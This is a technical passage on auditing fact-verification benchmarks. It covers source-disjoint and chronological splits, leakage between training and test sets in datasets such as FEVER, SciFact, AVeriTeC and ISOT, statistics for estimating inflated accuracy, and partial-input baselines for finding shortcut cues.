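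Separating events takes the most work because no field identifies them. Some datasets come with a substitute, such as clusters of news articles about the same event. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used such clusters in *Beyond Representational Similarity* to test whether their plagiarism detector confuses a shared topic with copying, and kept each cluster in one part of the split. They split their main data, 6,791 pairs of scientific documents, by groups of linked documents.

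Grouping claims by every relation at once usually fails, because each added relation merges more components. A builder can instead split by the one level that matches the intended use and report how much the parts still share at the other levels.

### How FEVER, VitaminC and SciFact divide their sources

FEVER's split keeps claims written from the same Wikipedia page together, but it doesn't separate the pages used as evidence. Annotators could take evidence from any page, and Thorne and colleagues report that 12.15% of claims draw on more than one page. For example, to verify that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs the page on the riots and the page on Los Angeles County. A claim in another part of the split can use the county page too. The rule's advantage is that each claim has exactly one source, so no component can grow beyond a single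 page's claims. To check for shared evidence, an auditor can count the pages that appear in the evidence lists of both training and validation.

VitaminC extends FEVER with claims about edits to Wikipedia. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) typically pair a claim with the sentence before an edit and the sentence after it, only one of which supports the claim. Splitting the 488,904 pairs at random would often put the same claim in the training set with one verdict and in the test set with another. Schuster and colleagues instead assigned whole articles at random, except that they kept any article that also occurs in FEVER in the same split as in FEVER. Any project that trains on both datasets, as theirs did, needs this second rule to keep articles in one dataset's training set out of the other's test set.

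SciFact has 809 training, 300 validation and 300 test claims. Wadden and colleagues give the verdict counts for each split but don't describe a rule for keeping claims about the same abstract together. Annotators wrote up to three claims from one citation sentence, and an expert then wrote negated versions of existing claims, so claims often share a source and some of these have opposite verdicts. If claims were assigned to splits at random, a test claim that shares its source with one other claim would have that claim in the training set about 57% of the time. Anyone who fine-tunes on SciFact should therefore compare the cited abstracts across splits before trusting the score to reflect performance on new papers.

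### Splitting by date

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) split the claims in *AVeriTeC* by date. The training set ends on 25 August 2020, the validation set on 31 October 2020 and the test set on 22 December 2021. They give two reasons. With a random split, evidence for a training claim from 2021 might settle a test claim from 2020. With a split by date, a language model whose pretraining data ends before the test period starts can't have read about the test claims. The second benefit no longer applies to current models, whose pretraining data runs well past 2021.

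Splitting by date does bring the first benefit, but it doesn't stop the training and test sets from sharing sources. Rumours come back after months or years, and the same politicians, newspapers and government statistics pages appear on both sides of the cut-off. Fact-checkers also return to the same claims. About 6% of the answers in AVeriTeC's validation set come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already published an article about the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had removed 537 duplicates from their initial 8,000 fact-check articles, but Lu and Setiawan still had to drop the 11 records with repeated verdict texts from their own chronological split.

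A split by components can still train a verifier on claims from 2021 and test it on claims from 2020, and the later claims may reveal how an earlier story ended. A builder who needs both separate sources and date order can choose a cut-off date, compute the components, and look for those with records on both sides of the date. Deleting the later records of these components leaves only new stories in the test set, while deleting their earlier records keeps the whole test set but shrinks the training set. The builder can also keep all the records and score the recurring claims separately, which makes sense if the system will encounter old rumours in use and may legitimately draw on what it learned about them in training.

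Another drawback of chronological splits is that each part reflects the news of its period. AVeriTeC's validation part covers less than ten weeks, just before a US presidential election. The share of refuted claims rises modestly, from 56.8% in training to 62.0% in the test part. The problem was worse in Lu and Setiawan's chronological split of QuanTemp++, a benchmark of numerical claims. Only about 39 of the 710 validation claims (5.5%) are supported, so Lu and Setiawan call their estimates for that verdict noisy.

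### When one page joins everything

A widely cited page can connect most of a dataset. If hundreds of health claims cite the same World Health Organization page, they all belong to one component of the graph, together with every other document that any of them cites. A false match between two records has a similar effect, because it joins everything connected to the first record with everything connected to the second.

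Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured how suddenly passages can merge into one large component when a builder combines two kinds of link. They studied six collections of instructions, such as repair guides and laboratory protocols, and linked passages that were nearly identical in wording or came from the same document. In Doc2Dial, a collection of 488 government-service documents, the largest component holds 1.3% of the passages with near-duplicate links alone, 1.6% with document links alone, and 98.8% with both. In the repair guides of MyFixit, combining the links raises the share from below 0.2% to 41.6%. It stays below 14% in the other four collections. Zheng and Xu knew about MyFixit beforehand, so two in six is not an estimate of how common the problem is, but it might occur whenever near-duplicate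 links and document links are used together.

The number of components is a poor warning sign, as MyFixit still has 5,375 of them. Zheng and Xu also report the *effective number of components*,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of records in component $j$. It equals the actual number if all components are the same size and falls towards 1 as one of them takes over. The six-claim example has shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 2.6. MyFixit's value is 5.8 and Doc2Dial's is 1.02.

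A component larger than the planned test part can't go into it. If the component holds less than 80% of the records, the builder can still put it into training, but the test part then contains only claims that no popular page connects to the rest. These claims may differ from ordinary ones in topic and difficulty. The builder can instead break up the component in several ways.

The easiest option is to ignore the popular page when building the graph. This keeps every record, but the page will then appear on both sides of the split. That is acceptable for a general reference page used to check a different fact in each claim. It is risky for an article that debunks one rumour, and the builder should check whether the records that share the page tend to have the same verdict.

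Another way is to delete the records that act as bridges. Removing c2 splits the first component of the example into c1 and c3, so the builder loses one claim and has four components. *FactNet* (2026), a multilingual resource with a claim-checking benchmark of 90,000 claims, applies this idea systematically. Its builders first assign the underlying facts to parts, then discard every record that refers to facts from different parts. They also build all training-time text, including text for training a retriever, only from facts in the training part, which prevents leakage that splitting the claims alone would allow.

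This second method biases the test towards simple claims. Suppose a builder assigns sources at random in the proportions 80/10/10. A claim with one source lands in the test part with probability 0.1. A claim with two sources lands there only if both sources do, which has probability 0.01. It is kept only if both sources land in the same part, which has probability $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$. About a third of the two-source claims are lost, and the test part ends up with a tenth of the two-source claims it would otherwise have had. These are among the claims a builder would most like to keep, because they require a verifier to combine documents.

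Deletion does less damage if the builder removes only the few records that connect dense clusters. Zheng and Xu cite earlier work on predicting which drugs act on which proteins, in which Guvenilir and Doğan found the same giant component and used both deletion and a repair based on such clusters. The deleted records are still likely to be claims with several sources, but fewer are lost.

### Uneven verdicts and too few groups

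Moving whole components makes it harder to control the mix of verdicts. The simplest remedy is to generate thousands of valid assignments at random and keep the one whose verdict and domain counts come closest to the targets. This method discards no records. The builder must choose by these counts alone, because choosing by a verifier's score would tune the test to that verifier.

If no assignment is close enough, the builder can drop surplus records from the test part. Equal verdict counts keep the majority-class baseline as low as possible. FEVER's test part has 3,333 claims for each verdict, while 55% of its training claims are supported. Balancing the verdicts this way loses records, and the resulting mix may be far from the one in use, since most claims that fact-checkers pick turn out to be refuted.

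Neither remedy helps with a verdict that is rare to begin with. Three of BioDivergence's six classes had at most seven examples each in the old test part and have none in the new one. Only more data can fix that, and until then papers should name the classes that the test can't measure, as Hossain and colleagues do. They treat only two classes as reliably measurable. Their model's accuracy rose from 0.588 to 0.693 even as its score on the main conflict class fell, and they attribute the rise to the loss of the three rare classes. But those classes made up at most 21 of the 2,500 old test rows, under 1%, so most of the rise must come from other differences between the versions, perhaps the mix of the remaining verdicts or the larger training part.

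A test part can also have plenty of records but few groups. *FindLink* (2026), a benchmark about connections between scientific findings, has 1,545 test questions, all from 8 of its 50 thematic clusters. Questions from one cluster tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. For $n$ questions in equal groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

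$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same group. With about 193 questions per cluster, even a small correlation of 0.05 (an invented value) would reduce 1,545 questions to the equivalent of about 146. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would grow from 1.0 to 3.3 points, enough to hide many of the differences between competing verifiers.

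The validation part needs the same care, because developers use it to choose thresholds and settings. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding unsupported passages in AI answers. Its programming examples are divided by software repository, with 35 for training, 6 for validation and 12 for testing. Because repositories differ greatly in size, the validation part has only 190 of the 18,524 examples. A threshold that works for those six repositories may not suit the twelve test repositories.

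*Grouped cross-validation* makes better use of a small number of groups. The builder divides the components into, for example, five folds, and each fold serves once as the test part while the others provide the training data. Every group counts towards the score, but a fine-tuned verifier has to be trained five times, and the largest component must fit into a fifth of the data. If a verifier is only prompted and its developers have tuned nothing on the benchmark, they can test it on all groups without folds. In either case, the uncertainty estimate should come from resampling whole groups, because resampling single records would treat the 1,545 questions as independent and give an error bar that is far too narrow.

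## Measuring how much shared sources raise accuracy

A split can contain a lot of overlap and still give a nearly correct score, because a verifier gains from a related training record only if it has memorized the record and the record points to the right verdict. Once an auditor has marked the test records that share a source with training, the simplest way to estimate the gain is to compare accuracy on those records with accuracy on the remaining, clean records.

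### The overlap identity

Let $w$ be the share of test records that overlap with training, $a_o$ the verifier's accuracy on them, and $a_c$ its accuracy on the clean records. The accuracy on the whole test part is the weighted average $A = w\,a_o + (1-w)\,a_c$. Subtracting $a_c$ from both sides gives

$$A - a_c = w\,(a_o - a_c)$$

The inflation is therefore the share of overlapping records times the accuracy gap between overlapping and clean records. In CARE-XAI, 33.6% of the test records repeat evidence from the other side of the split. In an invented example, a verifier that gets 90% of these records and 75% of the clean ones right has an overall accuracy of 80%, and the inflation is 0.336 × 0.15 = 0.050, or 5 points. This formula works for any score that is an average over records. Macro-F1 is not, so an auditor who uses it has to compute it both with and without the overlapping records.

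The 5 points are all inflation only if the two groups are equally hard. Often they aren't. A document that many claims rely on is more likely to end up on both sides of a split, and it may well concern a familiar topic that verifiers handle better anyway. Let $a_o^*$ be the accuracy that the verifier would have reached on the overlapping records if it had never trained on related ones. The gap then has two parts:

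$$a_o - a_c = (a_o - a_o^*) + (a_o^* - a_c)$$

Only the first part comes from the leak. If $a_o^*$ were 0.82 in the example, the inflation would be 0.336 × 0.08, or 2.7 points, and the other 2.4 points would arise because the overlapping records are easier. Overlapping records can also be harder than the rest, in which case the simple gap understates the inflation.

### Similar overlap, different gaps

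The amount of overlap alone reveals little about how much it raises accuracy, as two related tasks show. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three sets of factual questions that contained no exact duplicates. For each of 1,000 test questions per set, annotators checked up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase in training with the same answer, usually differing by only a word or two.

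In Open Natural Questions, one of the sets, 32.5% of the test questions were repeated from training. A BART model that answered from memory got 67.6% of the repeated questions right and 26.5% of all questions. This implies that it got only about 7% of the other questions right, so the overlap accounts for roughly 20 of its 26.5 points. Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that reads retrieved Wikipedia passages, scored 71.3% on repeated questions and 51.4% overall, which implies about 42% on the others. Its lead over BART was 25 points on the full test but about 35 points on the questions that weren't repeated, so the overlap made the lead look smaller. Part of the gap between repeated and other questions probably reflects difficulty, since Lewis and colleagues expected questions whose answers never occur in training to have rarer answers.

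They also tried a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question. It scored 26.7%, slightly more than BART. The same check is easy to run in claim checking, with a program that copies the verdict of the training record with the most similar evidence. If it clearly beats the majority-class baseline, memorising training records raises accuracy on that split.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports almost the same amount of overlap but hardly any effect. Its model judges whether a translation of a mathematics problem into computer-readable form is faithful to the original. Of 950 test rows, 31.4% repeat a problem statement from training word for word, but the score is 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 without the repeats. A model this accurate has little room to improve. Having seen a problem in training also isn't enough to judge a particular translation of it, and only 44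 rows repeat the translation too. Similarly, in claim checking, having seen an abstract in training isn't enough to judge every claim about it.

Removing overlapping test cases can change accuracy most where overlap is greatest, even if the model has memorised nothing. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a benchmark with overlap in 0.6%, 10.1% and 53.2% of test cases in three areas of biology. Removing those cases changed the results only slightly, and most in the area with the most overlap. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would overlapping records that were easier than the rest, because the change equals the overlapping share multiplied by the accuracy gap between overlapping and other cases, whatever causes that gap.

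### Memorised publishers in news data

The largest measured effects come from news reliability, where models label whole articles. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) used the NELA collection, which gives each article its publisher's reliability rating. They compared a random split between training and test sets with a publisher-disjoint split, which puts all of a publisher's articles in the same set. The table gives the percentage of articles that each model labelled correctly, with the standard deviation over five publisher-disjoint runs in brackets. Guessing would give 50%.

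| Model and input | Random split | Publisher-disjoint split | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45 | 67.18 (4.13) | 66.29 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22 | 70.40 (4.28) | 74.37 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94 | 80.36 (11.91) | 95.04 |

RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, loses more than 16 points on new publishers when it reads both title and article. For the test in the last column, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the publishers so that they no longer reflected reliability. A model could then succeed only by recognising an article's publisher and remembering its arbitrary rating. RoBERTa still got 95.04% right, so it could have done well on publishers it had seen in training in the same way.

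This experiment shows that the model can memorise publishers well enough to account for nearly all of its original score. It may not have done so when the ratings were real, because it might have learned something about reliability as well. But memorisation is the more likely explanation for much of the score, because the model loses accuracy on new publishers, as do the weaker models.

The size of the loss for RoBERTa with title and article is uncertain. Its five runs ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which publishers were in the evaluation part. A standard deviation of 11.91 over five runs gives a 95% margin of about 15 points for the mean, so the true loss could be from about 2 to 31 points. The title-only model's loss of 14.8 points is more certain, with a margin of about 5 points.

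Accuracy was higher for publishers that resembled a training publisher with the same rating. Models can therefore still gain some accuracy on a publisher-disjoint split by recognizing style, and they would probably be less accurate than average on a new kind of unreliable site.

Whether the whole loss counts as inflation depends on the verifier's intended use. Zhou and colleagues argue that a simple list can handle publishers that people have already rated, so the model only needs to handle unfamiliar ones. This argument is convincing when the goal is to block unreliable sites, and the publisher-disjoint score is then the relevant one. Later work has also split data by source. *TRACE* (2025) describes a web-reliability model whose developers assigned whole sources to training, validation or test, and *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) compares random splits with splits by source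 and by political leaning.

Most claim-checking datasets have a separate verdict for each claim, so knowing the publisher should help less than it does when all of a publisher's claims get the same label. It can still help a lot if the dataset's builder takes true claims from one set of outlets and false claims from another.

### Why duplicates explain so little in the ISOT corpus

In the ISOT news corpus, which Verma audited in September 2026, 19.4% of the test articles also appear in the training data, but removing the duplicates lowers F1 by only 0.70 points. The identity explains why the drop is so small. A classifier that gets about 99% of the clean articles right can score at most about one point higher on the repeated ones, which adds at most about 0.2 points (19.4% of one point) to its overall accuracy. The rest of the drop probably comes from the changed mix of real and fake articles,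 since 6,026 of the 6,251 duplicates were fake.

A small drop in accuracy after removing duplicates is weak evidence that a test is sound. The test may just be very easy, for example because models can guess the answer from the publisher's style.

Verma then trained the classifiers on some subject categories and tested them on others. The training articles included political news from Reuters, while the genuine test articles were world news. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Most of this 18.4-point loss occurred because fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new one.

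On the new topics, the classifier caught 95.0% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the genuine ones. To show how the share of fake articles affects F1, the table applies these rates to 1,000 articles with each mix.

| Share of fake articles | Fake articles caught | Genuine articles flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | 113 of 119 | 48 of 881 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
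| 46.1% | 438 of 461 | 30 of 539 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates in both rows. Only the number of genuine articles it can wrongly flag changes. *Prior matching* removes this effect by giving both tests the same class proportions. Verma kept all the fake test articles and drew random subsets of the genuine ones, sized to bring the fake share back to 46.1%. The average F1 over 20 draws was 0.9427. The change in class proportions therefore accounts for 13.6 of the 18.4 points, leaving 4.8.

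Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on fake and on genuine articles, doesn't depend on the mix of the two, and it fell by a similar amount, from 0.9910 to 0.9475. Verma also cites a fall in average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks fake articles above genuine ones, but wrongly treats it as unaffected by the mix. Even a random ranking has higher average precision when fake articles are more common, so balanced accuracy and prior-matched F1 are safer comparisons. Any source-disjoint split that changes the proportions of the verdicts needs the same correction, or an auditor will mistake a change in the mix for inflation.

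Even the remaining 4.8 points do not isolate the effect of shared sources. The split changed topics and types of outlet at the same time. Reuters also supplied the genuine articles on both sides of the split, so its house style could still help the classifier.

The language model DistilBERT scored higher than the other model on the random split but much lower on the new topics. Its F1 fell from 0.9993 to 0.2592, and it wrongly flagged about 77% of the genuine articles. Prior matching raised its F1 only to 0.6886. Its validation score of 0.9995 did not reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the training topics. A developer who chose between the two models by their random-split scores would have picked DistilBERT.

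Splitting the data by date revealed almost none of the effect of shared sources. The linear classifier's prior-matched F1 was 0.9914, the same as under the random split within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues trained models on news from 2018, tested them on each month of 2019, and likewise saw no clear decline over the year. Publishers keep their style from one year to the next, so a model that has memorised the style still does well on later articles.

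Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and no model beat the 56.4% accuracy of always choosing the majority class. This result does not measure inflation, though, because the texts differ greatly in length, with an average of 415 words per ISOT article and 18 per LIAR statement. A short statement without evidence may also give any model little information, so a fair comparison would need a model trained on LIAR's own statements.

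### Untrained models as a control

CARE-XAI is more relevant to the question because its records are claims. Deka and Singh scored several types of system on the full test split and again without the 591 rows that their evidence filter removed. The table shows each type of system's input and average macro-F1.

| System | Trained on CARE-XAI? | Input at test time | Full | Filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
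| Classifiers | Yes, on claims | Claim | 0.5472 | 0.5294 | −0.018 |
| Fine-tuned language models | Yes, on claims and evidence | Claim | 0.4475 | 0.4413 | −0.006 |
| Base language models | No | Claim | 0.3940 | 0.3564 | −0.038 |
| Base language models with retrieval | No | Claim and PubMed abstracts | 0.3855 | 0.3607 | −0.025 |

The classifiers' loss of 0.018 cannot be taken as the amount by which shared evidence inflated their score, because the base models in the last two rows lost twice as much without ever training on the benchmark. They could not have memorised its training records, so their loss must have another cause. The removed test items may have been easier, or removing them may have changed the mix of verdicts and topics. Base models may also know some of the material from pretraining, but the benchmark's split does not affect that.

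Untrained models therefore work as a control group. If the removed rows were equally easy for every system, any benefit from memorised training records would show up as an extra loss for the trained systems. Instead, the classifiers lost 0.020 less than the base models, and the fine-tuned models lost 0.031 less. Under the same assumption, this would mean that the related training records had hurt the trained systems. That is possible if related claims often had opposite verdicts, but it is at least as likely that the removed rows were not equally easy for all systems. In either case, the drops are not evidence of memorisation.

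They can't rule it out either, because CARE-XAI's overlap is almost entirely in the evidence, and none of the systems was both trained and tested with evidence from the benchmark. The classifiers in this comparison were trained and tested on claims alone, so they never received the repeated abstracts. The fine-tuned models were trained with the reference evidence but tested on claims alone, so they could benefit from the overlap only if a claim was enough to trigger what they had learned from an abstract. The models with retrieval received abstracts at test time but had not been trained on the benchmark.

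Shared evidence could inflate accuracy most for a verifier that reads the reference evidence in both training and testing. Deka and Singh's classifiers that were given this evidence averaged 0.692 on the full test part, but the filtered comparison covers only classifiers that saw the claim alone. The effect of CARE-XAI's shared evidence on a verifier that could use it is therefore unmeasured. Before interpreting a filtered score, an auditor should check that the system could read the overlapping field in both training and testing.

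With a suitable trained verifier, an auditor can subtract the control's gap from the verifier's:

$$\text{inflation} \approx w\,\big[(a_o - a_c)_{\text{trained}} - (a_o - a_c)_{\text{untrained}}\big]$$

Suppose the trained verifier again scores 0.90 and 0.75, and an untrained one that reads the same input scores 0.70 and 0.62. The estimate is then 0.336 × (0.15 − 0.08), or 2.4 points instead of 5. Subtracting 0.08 assumes that the overlapping records are easier for both verifiers by the same amount. This is doubtful when their accuracies are far apart, because a verifier near 100% can improve only slightly on easier records.

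### Changing the training data instead

A more reliable method leaves the test alone and changes what the verifier learns from:

1. Find all training records that share a source with a test record.
2. Replace them with unrelated records that have the same verdicts and similar topics.
3. Train one verifier on the original data and another on the altered data, with the same settings.
4. Score both on the same test records, and repeat with several random seeds.

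Because the test records stay the same, differences in their difficulty cancel out, and the difference in overall accuracy estimates the inflation directly. Replacing the training records is better than deleting them, because a smaller training set would itself lower accuracy. The method requires several training runs and a supply of spare records. For a prompted verifier, an auditor can instead replace the demonstrations in the prompt, which takes much less compute.

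Filtering out test problems that share a source with the training data is impractical when nearly all of them do. In the mathematics benchmark *WirelessMathBench-XL*, only 34 of the 800 test problems come from papers that contributed nothing to training. At an accuracy of 50%, a score on 34 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, too wide to reveal any plausible inflation. The benchmark's developers also provide a split that separates the papers, but they warn that anyone making claims about it must retrain the models. The old training set includes problems from papers in the new test set.

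### Uncertainty when claims share documents

Most of the effects above amount to a few points, so the margin of error decides whether an auditor can detect them. Claims about the same document are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of claims. With $m$ claims per document and a correlation of $\rho$ between a verifier's results on two of them, it shrinks by a factor called the *design effect*,

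$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If a test set has 1,000 claims, five per document, and a within-document correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The claims then carry as much information as about 455 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

An auditor doesn't have to guess $\rho$, because the verifier's results already contain the information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the *clustered standard error*. The auditor subtracts the average score from each record's score and adds up these deviations within each group. If $D_c$ is the sum for group $c$ and $n$ is the number of records, the clustered error is almost exactly

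$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

A correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If a verifier tends to get all of a document's claims right or all of them wrong, those scores' deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the error in the accuracy estimate grows.

Miller measured the effect on three tests from other tasks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which puts each mathematics problem in ten languages. The MGSM ratio corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic for some tests. The correction can also be minor, as on the reading test RACE-H, where the ratio was 1.10.

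The estimate of inflation also has a margin of error. In the first example, with 336 overlapping and 664 clean claims, the ordinary formula gives an inflation of 5.0 points, plus or minus 1.5. A design effect of 2.2 widens the margin to 2.3 points. The estimate would still be clearly above zero, but an estimate of 2 points from the same test would not be.

Retraining gives a more precise estimate because both verifiers judge the same claims, so Miller's method can compare their results claim by claim. In this example, each verifier's clustered standard error is about 1.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of 5.2 points for the difference. If the two verifiers' results have a correlation of 0.8 (again an invented value), the margin shrinks to 2.3 points. These margins don't include random variation between training runs, so the auditor also needs to train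 with several seeds.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, calculated their margins by resampling instead. They used 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER's adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0. They grouped variants of the same claim into families and drew whole families at random.

These methods need a reasonable number of groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the normal approximation can give misleading intervals on small tests, even with the correction for groups. It proposes a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

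## Testing whether the verdict can be guessed without checking the claim

A source-disjoint split does not remove shortcut cues, and auditors rarely find them by reading the records. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, explain that people judge examples one at a time, but cues show up only across a whole dataset, where a trained model finds them easily. An auditor therefore trains models without some of the input needed to check a claim and measures how often they still predict the correct verdict.

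### A ladder of baselines

It makes sense to start with the baselines that are cheapest to run and easiest to interpret.

| Baseline | What the model sees | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Only the verdict counts in the training part | Nothing yet; this is the floor for the other scores |
| Metadata only | Speaker, publisher, date or topic tag | The way the builder collected the records gives verdicts away |
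| Surface features | Length, negation, hedging words | True and false claims differ in style |
| Bag of words | The claim's words, without their order | Certain words or topics go with one verdict |
| Claim-only model | The whole claim | The wording contains cues, or the model knows the facts |
| Evidence-only model | The evidence without the claim | The way the builder gathered evidence gives verdicts away |
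| Word overlap | How many of the claim's words occur in the evidence | Matching words is enough, without understanding either text |

Feng and colleagues describe four steps for building a partial-input baseline. The auditor chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test record down to that part, trains a new model from scratch, and scores it on the reduced test records. The training step is needed because withholding evidence from a finished verifier measures how well it performs with missing input, and its score may be far below what a model can reach by learning from the claims alone. In the CARE-XAI experiments of Deka and Singh, the language models trained with evidence but tested on claims alone averaged about 0.10 lower in macro-F1 than the classifiers trained on claims alone.

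Before running this test, the auditor should also remove source overlap between the training and test sets. Otherwise a claim-only model can score well because it was trained on a near-duplicate of the test claim, and the auditor will wrongly attribute the score to a shortcut cue.

### Majority class and metadata

Reporting a classifier's accuracy without the majority-class baseline can make a harmless dataset look broken. *Judging by the Cover* audits OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with a classifier that sees only surface features, and it labels 75.0% of the answers correctly. But three out of four answers in the quiz are wrong, so a rule that rejects every answer does equally well. The classifier's AUC is 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the features reveal little about which answers are right.

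Metadata can be a strong cue even if the verifier never receives it, because a claim's wording often reveals its period, publisher or speaker. In Verma's news corpus, the subject tag alone gave a perfect score. Dates often predict the verdict too. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 75 datasets and, for those with time information, trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the date alone. For tweets without a date, they used the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which encode its posting time.

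The test exposed extreme problems in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of rumours, and smaller ones in MediaEval and Rumors. These problems arise when a dataset's builder collects true and false items in different periods, because a model can then learn that one news event means "true" and another means "false". Most of the datasets have no dates, so nobody can run this test on them.

### Six surface features

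*Judging by the Cover*, from September 2026, describes an audit that takes minutes and needs no language model. For each text, a program computes six numbers:

- whether the text starts with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of hedging words such as "probably"
- the number of words
- their average length
- the share of distinct words among all words

A logistic regression then predicts from these numbers whether the text is true. On TruthfulQA, a related test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the classifier receives 1,580 answers, one correct and one incorrect for each of 790 questions, without the questions themselves. The audit uses five-fold grouped cross-validation, keeping the two answers to each question in the same fold. The classifier labels 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

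Negation explains most of this. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592.

The AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA comes mainly from answer length. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without word count and the two features on word length and variety, the AUC falls to 0.544. The 10,000 HaluBench examples taken from HaluEval QA have the same flaw, with an AUC of 0.971. A hallucination detector could therefore do very well on two thirds of HaluBench by flagging long answers.

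The two claim-checking datasets in the audit look much cleaner, with AUCs of 0.578 for FEVER and 0.550 for VitaminC. Both differ reliably from 0.5, but with 54,012 claims in VitaminC, even a tiny effect would be statistically reliable. The low AUC for FEVER, however, is misleading.

### FEVER and the phrases that mark refuted claims

The best-known case in claim checking is still the claim-only model that Schuster and colleagues trained on FEVER in 2019. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, which reached 61.7% accuracy without evidence. Always choosing the majority class gives 33.3%, and NSMN, then a leading system that used the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher than BERT. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) reports 86.9% for a BERT model trained on claims together with evidence. BERT's gain over the majority-class baseline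 was therefore about half as large without evidence as with it.

To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked all bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) by *local mutual information*:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $w$ is a bigram and $l$ is a verdict. Among all bigram occurrences in the data, $p(w,l)$ is the share that are $w$ in a claim with verdict $l$, and $p(l)$ is the share that are in claims with verdict $l$. $p(l\mid w)$ is the share of the occurrences of $w$ that are in claims with verdict $l$. The logarithm is positive if $w$ is more common than expected in claims with that verdict, and $p(w,l)$ gives more weight to frequent phrases.

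Suppose a dataset has 100,000 bigram occurrences and 30,000 of them are in refuted claims, so $p(l) = 0.3$. The counts in this table are invented.

| Bigram | All occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI × 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 3,923 |
| in the | 4,000 | 1,240 | 0.31 | 407 |
| purple submarine | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 36 |
| one of | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | −811 |

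For "did not", $p(w,l)$ is 400/100,000 = 0.004, and the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.30 is 0.981, so the product is about 0.0039. A ranking by share alone would put "purple submarine" first, although a phrase that occurs three times can hardly help a model. But LMI can rank a very common phrase high even when its link to the verdict is weak, as it does with "in the" here. An auditor should read the two columns together.

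In FEVER's training set, the top five bigrams for refuted claims are "did not", "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". Refuted claims contain 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set and 90% in the development set. For "yet to", the shares are 90% and 96%. A model that learns these phrases in training can therefore use them to guess verdicts on the test. The phrases come from the annotators. Some seem to have switched to phrases such as "failed to" when FEVER's interface discouraged them from adding "not".

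A claim-only model might also succeed because its earlier training covered the facts. Schuster and colleagues tested this with InferSent, a simpler model that represents each word as a list of numbers. It classified 57.3% of claims correctly when those numbers came from earlier training on a large body of text, which gave them some information about the world, and 54.1% when they were random. Most of its success must therefore come from patterns in FEVER's claims. BERT's extra 4.4 points are harder to interpret because its pretraining included Wikipedia, the source of the claims.

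The six-feature audit underestimates this problem because seven of FEVER's top ten bigrams, including "yet to", "refused to" and "unable to", contain none of the 14 negation words on its list. *Judging by the Cover* reports that adding words such as "unable" and "fails" to the list changes almost nothing, but that check covered only TruthfulQA.

FEVER also passes the keyword test of Thibault and colleagues, who trained a random forest on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset after removing stop words. Standard lists of stop words include "not" and "did", so the test may have discarded FEVER's main cue before training. A dataset that passes the simpler tests should still be tested with a model that sees only the claim.

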